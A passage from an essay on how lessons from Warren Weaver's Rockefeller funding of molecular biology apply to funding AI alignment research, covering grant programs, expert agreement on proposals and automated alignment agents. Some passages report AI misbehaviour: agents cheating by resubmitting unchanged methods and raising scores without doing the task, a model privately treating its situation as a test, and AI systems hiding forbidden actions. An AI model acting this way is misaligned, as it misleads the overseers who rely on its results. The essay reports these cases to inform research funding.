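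The project's grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, or $600,000. That is close to Weaver's typical project grant of $20,000 over three years, which would be worth around $500,000 today. Unlike Weaver's biologists, alignment researchers need large amounts of computing power, so the project can offer cloud computing along with cash, much as Weaver paid for time on a cyclotron.

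Two of the grants show what AISI hopes to get from other sciences. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work on optimizers, the procedures that adjust an AI model's internal numbers during training. Many settings of those numbers can perform equally well on the training data, and researchers find it hard to predict which one an ordinary optimizer will reach. Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, helped develop a method that treats training like the motion of a particle whose total energy stays constant. The method should reach different settings with known probabilities, and she and Ganguli will test whether this lets them steer training toward a well-behaved model. Their project applies a technique from physics to an existing problem in another field, as Weaver wanted physicists to do.

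The second grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, who study how rules and information change what people do when their interests differ. They plan to apply this work to AI systems. A developer can choose what an AI system remembers, for example by removing a conversation from its memory, whereas an employer cannot make a worker forget one. Bergemann and Morris want to know when this would make the system easier to control.

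AISI also runs a Challenge Fund, described in its *Grants*, which pays £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security, including misuse and cyberattacks. Applicants must propose work that "would not otherwise occur without this funding," almost exactly the test Weaver set in 1933. But the fund normally pays monthly in arrears, and only after recipients report on agreed milestones. Weaver mostly waited until a grant ended to judge whether the work had been worthwhile. A new organization without savings might struggle to pay staff on AISI's terms.

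Coefficient Giving resembles Weaver's division more closely, because its staff choose fields and then find and judge grants within them. In February 2025 the organization, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research and planned to spend about $40 million over five months. Applicants first submitted a 300-word description of their idea. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes the organization as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. But in July Berger expected well under half of the new donors' money to follow his organization's advice, because the OpenAI Foundation would make its own decisions.

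Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has a smaller program. In early 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety, an average of about $370,000 each. It is also a partner in the Alignment Project.

Fellowships are a cheaper way to attract people from other sciences. Since 2022 the PIBBSS fellowship has paired researchers who study intelligent behavior in natural and social systems, from fields such as neuroscience and evolutionary biology, with mentors in AI safety. It lasts about three months, which is enough time to try the subject. But Delbrück had about two years on his fellowship in America, and he needed some of that time to find phage as a research subject.

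| Funder | Who decides | What the money pays for | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver in the 1930s | Officers choose, trustees approve | Named scientists' work in chosen fields | Usually three years, later often five; renewable |
| FreakTakes's proposal | One trusted manager | Whatever one very young field needs | Many years |
| Alignment Project | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | Projects of £50,000 to £1 million | One round so far; no common project length announced |
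| Coefficient Giving | Its own program staff | Research, organizations and training | Varies by grant |
| PIBBSS | Program staff and mentors | Researchers from other sciences | About three months |

Weaver's officers also sought out many of their recipients and, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, persuaded them to take up biology. An open call can reach many more people, including some no officer would have thought to visit, but only those who see it and already think they have something to offer will apply. The Alignment Project's first call was open for six weeks, and a physicist who has never considered alignment is unlikely to write a good proposal in that time.

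Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the AI safety community built its own system for training, funding and publishing because its members thought academic research was too slow. Newcomers can start quickly and publish online within weeks. But university scientists who take part may get little credit for it in their own departments, whereas Weaver's physicists and chemists could usually publish in journals their colleagues respected.

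Funders have not yet shown that they will keep paying these newcomers. In March 2026, AISI's *Our priority research areas* told researchers to expect a second round of the Alignment Project that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A biologist who did well on one of Weaver's three-year grants could reasonably hope for another. With less assurance of renewal, an economist who has just received a first alignment grant has less reason to give up other work.

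## Where the comparison with AI alignment holds and where it fails

A funder could fairly easily make alignment grants longer and more secure. Other differences between alignment and the biology of the 1930s are harder to remove, because Weaver's method depended on conditions he did not create. Physics already had instruments that biologists could use, most of his grantees worked in established disciplines, few other funders competed to support them, and he had decades to work. How far donors should copy him depends on which of these conditions hold for alignment.

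### Tools from other sciences

Weaver's biologists needed instruments because the molecules they studied were too small to see. By contrast, anyone with a copy of an AI model can read every number inside it exactly, change any of them and run the model again. No biologist has had that kind of access to a cell. But reading the numbers isn't enough to understand what the model is doing with them. Alignment researchers still need an instrument for interpreting them, and no older science seems to have one ready.

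Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, have therefore built many of their own tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses two trained copies of a language model. The first copy converts a snapshot of the original model's internal activity into a description in ordinary language, and the second tries to reconstruct the snapshot from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot. While auditing Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

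However, the training does not directly reward a description for being true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the state of interpretability, warns that the describing model can invent thoughts the original model never had. A biochemist who doubted an ultracentrifuge reading could check it against the physics of friction and diffusion. There is no comparable theory for checking these descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other interpretability methods.

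Neuroscience is the most obvious science to borrow from, since neuroscientists also study large networks of simple units. Interpretability took much of its basic approach from computational neuroscience. Adam Shai, replying to Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), calls this unfortunate because computational work on brains has itself turned out to be very hard. Interpretability researchers have also borrowed some mathematics from physics, including renormalization, which describes a system at coarser scales while keeping what matters. *Other interpretability*, a page in a survey of AI safety research, lists such work in a category with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time researchers. These methods are promising, but none has yet had a success in alignment comparable to the success X-rays had with minerals before anyone tried them on proteins.

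The case for borrowing ideas is stronger. A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s that flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. The engineers had many measures of reliability, but they checked only whether the automation met its specification. Human factors researchers, who study how people use machines, came from outside and introduced concepts such as "mode confusion," in which pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing.

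This example supports recruiting outsiders, but it fits Abir-Am's criticism of Weaver better than it fits his usual practice. She argued that a new discipline needed more than borrowed techniques, and the aviation engineers already had plenty of techniques but lacked a concept. Although a donor can buy a centrifuge for a laboratory that lacks one, the only way to fund the search for a missing concept is to pay thoughtful people from other fields to spend enough time on the problem, and most of them won't find it.

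### Whether alignment has a paradigm

Weaver's record is weak evidence for funding a field without a paradigm, because he mostly avoided doing so. The biochemists and geneticists he paid already knew what a good result looked like, and he declined to build biophysics partly because it lacked shared problems and methods. Many alignment researchers call their field preparadigmatic, and if they are right, it looks more like biophysics than like biochemistry or genetics.

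*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three uses of the word "alignment." Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the tasks its users and developers give it. Others ask whether its use worsens social problems such as misinformation and inequality. A third group, which used the phrase "AI alignment" first, wants to prevent future systems from pursuing harmful goals and escaping human control.

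These aims can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements helps by the first two standards, but it also makes the model more competent. Someone worried about a system that hides its goals may object unless the training comes with other safeguards. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same successful experiment was progress. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the researcher Nora Ammann's attempts to determine what should count as evidence in alignment and how to measure progress. The paper proposes rules such as announcing an experiment's plan in advance. Geneticists in Morgan's laboratory did not need to settle questions like these before mapping another gene.

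Parts of AI alignment look more mature. Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal parts, already has a paradigm. In Sharkey's account, it has gone through two waves of research, and the second has entered what Kuhn called a crisis, when researchers can no longer solve the field's puzzles within its existing paradigm. Critics reply that having a paradigm is little comfort if it doesn't address the most important problems. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that the field lacks a paradigm.

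The current argument in interpretability resembles the one in 1930 over whether proteins had any definite structure. Many researchers came to believe that a typical artificial neuron, one of the simple units in a network, mixes unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If such mixing is arbitrary, researchers have to separate the concepts with a second model before they can study the network.

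In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. In InceptionV1, an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. With ordinary improvements to the network's design, and no change in its size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks researchers can now do "rapid normal science," Kuhn's term for puzzle-solving within a paradigm. If that is right, interpretability is a good candidate for the kind of grants Weaver made. But even a complete catalog of neurons would not show whether a model is safe, just as purifying a protein did not show how it worked.

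Other alignment researchers think Kuhn is the wrong guide and a large engineering project such as the Apollo program is a better one. Kuhn wrote mostly about scientists who want to explain nature and who may disagree about what an explanation is. Alignment researchers want to build an AI system that is good for people, so they supposedly agree about the goal and are unsure only of the means. On this view, any future theory of AI systems will probably be messy, like biology, and most of the work will be building, measuring and fixing.

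Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) contain a small example of work that succeeded with a target, a deadline and a human result to match, without prior agreement on a theory. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. By January 1, 2027, the method had to do at least as well against the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic had only moderate confidence of success, but it built an automated system and met the goal on October 6.

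That goal concerned misuse by people, though, and Anthropic could measure success directly. Apollo's engineers could too, since they understood the physics of flight and could test an engine on the ground. In alignment, the system that matters most may not exist yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025, posting as evhub) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Given Jha and colleagues' three definitions, researchers may also agree less about the goal than the Apollo comparison implies.

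The engineering model is therefore better where someone can write a decisive test, and Weaver's model is better where a working discipline lacks a method or a collaborator. Neither helps much in working out how people could check the aims of a system more capable than they are, so the history of molecular biology offers little reassurance to a donor who wants to fund research on that problem.

### How often experts agree about proposals

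Without an agreed standard, a funder also has trouble telling good proposals from bad ones. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this difficulty in *TASTE*. They had an AI model write 135 research proposals on AI safety and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two in the other pair.

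| Judgments compared | Agreement | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 19 |

Discussion made no difference overall. Agreement rose clearly above the 50 percent expected by chance only when a researcher was strongly confident after discussing the proposals, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear favorite, and estimated that experts would agree with the chosen answer 77 percent of the time.

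Low agreement can make individual judges look worse than they are. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently prefers it with probability p. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is:

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 68 percent corresponds to a p of 80 percent, and 53 percent to about 62 percent. A majority of five researchers with a p of 62 percent would choose the better proposal about 72 percent of the time. This estimate is optimistic, because people trained in the same small field probably share some mistakes, and 53 percent agreement is too close to chance to be sure that the judges did better than guessing. Still, the result suggests that a funder should combine several opinions. The single trusted manager that FreakTakes recommends would do well only if their judgment were much better than that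 of the people in this study.

The experiment may make alignment look harder to judge than it is. One model wrote all the proposals, and earlier filtering had removed the weakest, so the rest may have been of similar quality. The researchers had 90 minutes to score about 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, which comes to roughly ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* thought this was too little for a considered opinion. The experiment also had no comparison group, such as biochemists judging biochemistry, so the results do not show that alignment is unusually hard to judge.

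The reasons for disagreement are more useful to a funder than the percentages. According to Baig and colleagues, 32 percent of disagreements arose because someone misread a proposal, found the text confusing or did not know about earlier work. A visit like those Weaver's officers made could clear up many of these. But 23 percent came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work on other models, and 21 percent from different views of what makes research valuable. An officer could discover these disagreements by talking to people but would then have to take a side.

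Weaver had similar trouble with Dorothy Wrinch's theory of proteins, and solved it by asking Linus Pauling. Within two years Pauling published a calculation showing that Wrinch's proposed structure should be unstable. Alignment also has experts, but for many of its central questions they have no calculation as decisive as Pauling's.

### Decades and months

Max Perutz received his first foundation grant in 1939 and published the shape of hemoglobin in 1960. Few people in AI expect to have that long. Lermen (2026) collects some of their forecasts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated system for AI research by 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that AI research would happen without human involvement by the end of 2028. Both work for companies that benefit from such expectations. But in a separate set of interviews, 20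 of 25 leading researchers from industry and universities named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

A three-year grant that started in January 2027 would end a year after Clark's date. If he is right, even one of Weaver's ordinary project grants would be too slow, and the average of nineteen years between the foundation's support and a Nobel Prize is irrelevant to what donors should do. Open Philanthropy seems to have taken some account of this. When it called for research on measuring what AI systems can do, it expected grants to last between six months and two years.

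Comparing calendar years exaggerates the difference, because alignment experiments can be very fast. A maize geneticist in the 1930s got one generation a year, whereas an alignment researcher can retrain a small model in half an hour. Much of the delay in biology came from growing organisms, purifying substances and building apparatus. A program that took twenty years then might take two or three now if progress depends on how many experiments researchers can run. The reduction would be smaller if the limit is how long people take to have a good idea or change their minds.

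AI models also change while people study them, so a result about one model may not hold for its successor, and researchers have to keep checking. Hemoglobin was the same molecule in 1960 as in 1939, so Perutz's early measurements kept their value. Weaver's patience made sense partly because his grantees were accumulating facts about things that stayed the same. A donor can still reasonably put some money into slow work, since Clark's forecast leaves a 40 percent chance that people will still be involved in AI research after 2028. But the case for slow work depends on that chance, which Weaver's success does not increase.

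### How much weight a donor has

Weaver's $2 million a year was a large share of the research money available in the United States, and a scientist he turned down often had no other source of funding. Alignment donors hold no comparable position in AI as a whole. AI companies decide which models to build and when to release them, and they can hire the researchers donors want to support.

A funder of AI safety research can lose its own researchers to an AI company, as Open Philanthropy lost Joe Carlsmith. He joined in early 2019 and came to lead a team studying the risks of advanced AI. In the autumn of 2025, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he left for Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. One career does not prove a trend, but in the 1930s a foundation officer could steer scientists by offering money for the work he preferred,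 and in 1935 it would have been hard to find a company that competed with the Rockefeller Foundation for people studying proteins.

The companies also control much of what researchers need to study. A biologist could breed fruit flies in milk bottles, but the most capable models belong to the companies that train them, and outsiders can't look inside them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release because they worked at Anthropic. Computing is expensive too. Baig and colleagues describe proposals for Anthropic's four-month fellowships that allow up to $15,000 a month for computing. At that rate, three years would cost $540,000, nearly as much as an average Alignment Project grant.

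Donors have much more influence within alignment research. The survey that estimated 30 to 60 people in one part of interpretability also estimates, on its page *Reverse engineering*, that the largest part has 100 to 200 full-time researchers. If each researcher cost $400,000 a year, including computing, supporting both groups would cost between $52 million and $104 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $1 billion for a single year. Funding all of the Alignment Project's 800 or so applicants at its average grant would have cost about $480 million.

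A large AI donor could match Weaver's influence over a research field but not over the technology the field studies. This limit matters less if companies want to use the results. A company has good reason to adopt a cheap way of making its models more honest. It has less reason to adopt a method that delays a release or shows that a finished model is unsafe, and a donor who funds the research cannot make it do so.

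### Work that AI agents can do

Weaver's program was partly an effort to recruit researchers, as are most proposals to build up the field of alignment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. But they responded to this shortage by building AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to do some of the research.

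Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes AI agents that worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This resembles the problem people will face when AI systems know more than they do. The measure of success was how much of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers a method could close. The paper reports that the agents closed 97 percent of the gap on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined research, at a cost of about $18,000. They did better than the human researchers who had worked on the same problem.

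Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tried the approach on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success). For each failure, five agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model. Each test took about half an hour on one processor, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents could read one another's results but were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

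For each benchmark, or standard test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 40 to 85 out of 100, for example, closes 75 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third scores zero, so agents could not succeed by neglecting one test. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

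The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, with the smallest gain on sycophancy and the largest on reward hacking. On all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Trying many methods against a single benchmark did not produce a general improvement, which suggests that varied tests were important.

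Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference. A 48-hour run by five agents cost $960 in AI use, at about $4 an hour for each agent, while eight hours of one person's work cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

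The contest somewhat favored the agents, which could test and revise about 150 methods, while the people submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well the winner performs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points, and they don't claim that the results apply to research that is hard to measure. Within those limits, a donor has little reason to use a three-year grant to hire someone to search for a better way to reduce sycophancy in a small model.

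AI agents change the kind of labor that alignment needs. When a problem is well defined and has a reliable test, they can do something like the job of the twenty assistants Pauling wanted in 1944. Someone still has to define the problem and build the test, and the agents have no goal to work toward when a failure is too new or rare to have a test. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose the benchmarks and refine what the agents find.

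People also have to check the work. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three projects at the organization Arcadia Impact, describes runs that each left a couple of hundred batches of changes written in dense jargon. Researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The agents also tended to raise the measured score without achieving the task's purpose.

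Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They point out that an overall judgment of safety combines many findings, and that agents with the same training will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three tests has a 10 percent chance of missing a danger. All three will miss it once in a thousand cases if their errors are independent, but could miss it once in ten if they share one mistaken assumption.

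This is a good reason to keep recruiting people, particularly from different disciplines. They are useful partly because their mistakes are less likely to match those of the agents or of one another. AI systems also can't yet take over the judging. The best model in Baig and colleagues' study agreed with the experts' choices 60 percent of the time, while other experts would agree an estimated 77 percent of the time.

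### Understanding and safety

Weaver's program succeeded when it produced new understanding, and nobody had to apply that knowledge by a particular date. He promised his trustees practical benefits, but it was enough for him to describe basic research as not yet ready for application. Alignment researchers need AI systems to be safe by the time companies release them, whether or not anyone fully understands those systems.

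Anthropic's interpretability team has felt this pressure. For years it mainly pursued a complete account of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team now favors research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read what they do write may miss more of what the models are doing. AI systems have also attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

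Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for testing research against measurable tasks connected to safety. One of Nanda's examples was an Anthropic study in which a simple adjustment to a model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. If two leading teams have stopped seeking a complete understanding of models, a donor might conclude that the field can do without Weaver's patient approach.

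Two papers offer good replies. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that good behavior in tests is not enough, because people need to understand AI well enough to anticipate harmful aims before they cause damage. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that a team cannot pursue understanding and measurable results at the same time, because only work that improves the numbers survives. Robert Kohler similarly argued that Weaver's preference for new techniques favored research that could produce results soon.

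The companies' change of direction also strengthens one part of the case for donors. Weaver's test in 1933 was whether work would happen without a donor, and slower research on how AI models think is less likely to do so if company teams concentrate on the next 18 months. The gap is only partial, because Lindsey's team has not abandoned such research and Cammarata works for another company that pursues it. Given the forecasts for 2028, the slower research may also finish too late to be useful.

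Mistakes also have different consequences in the two fields. The foundation lost the money for one fellowship on Wrinch's failed theory, whereas a mistaken belief that an AI system is safe could lead a company to release it. Weaver could judge his program by its few great successes and ignore the failures. A donor who funds research that companies will use to decide whether a model is safe also has to worry about results that look successful but are wrong.

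### Practices that carry over

Some of Weaver's practices suit alignment even though his circumstances were different. One is to start with a small grant and renew it when the work goes well. TASTE found that experienced researchers could barely agree on written proposals, so a funder will learn more from a few months of someone's results than from another round of reviews. The renewal has to come quickly, and the recipient needs to know in advance that it is likely. Otherwise a scientist with a secure post in another field has no reason to risk the time.

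It also still makes sense for funders to visit researchers, particularly those in established departments who have not thought of applying for grants. The physicists and chemists Weaver funded kept their own posts, colleagues and standards while they worked on biological problems. Alignment lacks agreed standards of its own, so it can use researchers who bring standards from other fields. A statistician can recognize a badly designed test of an AI system without first deciding which of the three definitions of alignment is correct.

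Max Delbrück's fellowship is a better example for alignment funders than the average project grant, because the foundation kept paying him when he switched from fruit flies to phage. An alignment researcher may need to change subjects for more practical reasons, because AI agents have solved the original problem or a new model has made it irrelevant. A three-year grant tied to one project could leave a good scientist finishing work that nobody needs.

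The foundation's small grants for shared resources, such as the seed exchange at Cornell and the fly stocks at Cold Spring Harbor, may be the part of its program that applies best to alignment. Alignment researchers also need shared resources, such as well-tested benchmarks, open models that anyone can examine, and deliberately deceptive models on which they can practice detecting deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained tools for several open models. Automation makes this kind of support more valuable, since agents can try hundreds of methods in two days once somebody has built a good test.

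Weaver checked results by asking one grantee to judge another, and scientific debate eventually settled the remaining questions. A funder of alignment research should also pay separate groups, which use different methods and different AI models, to try to find flaws in important results before companies rely on them.
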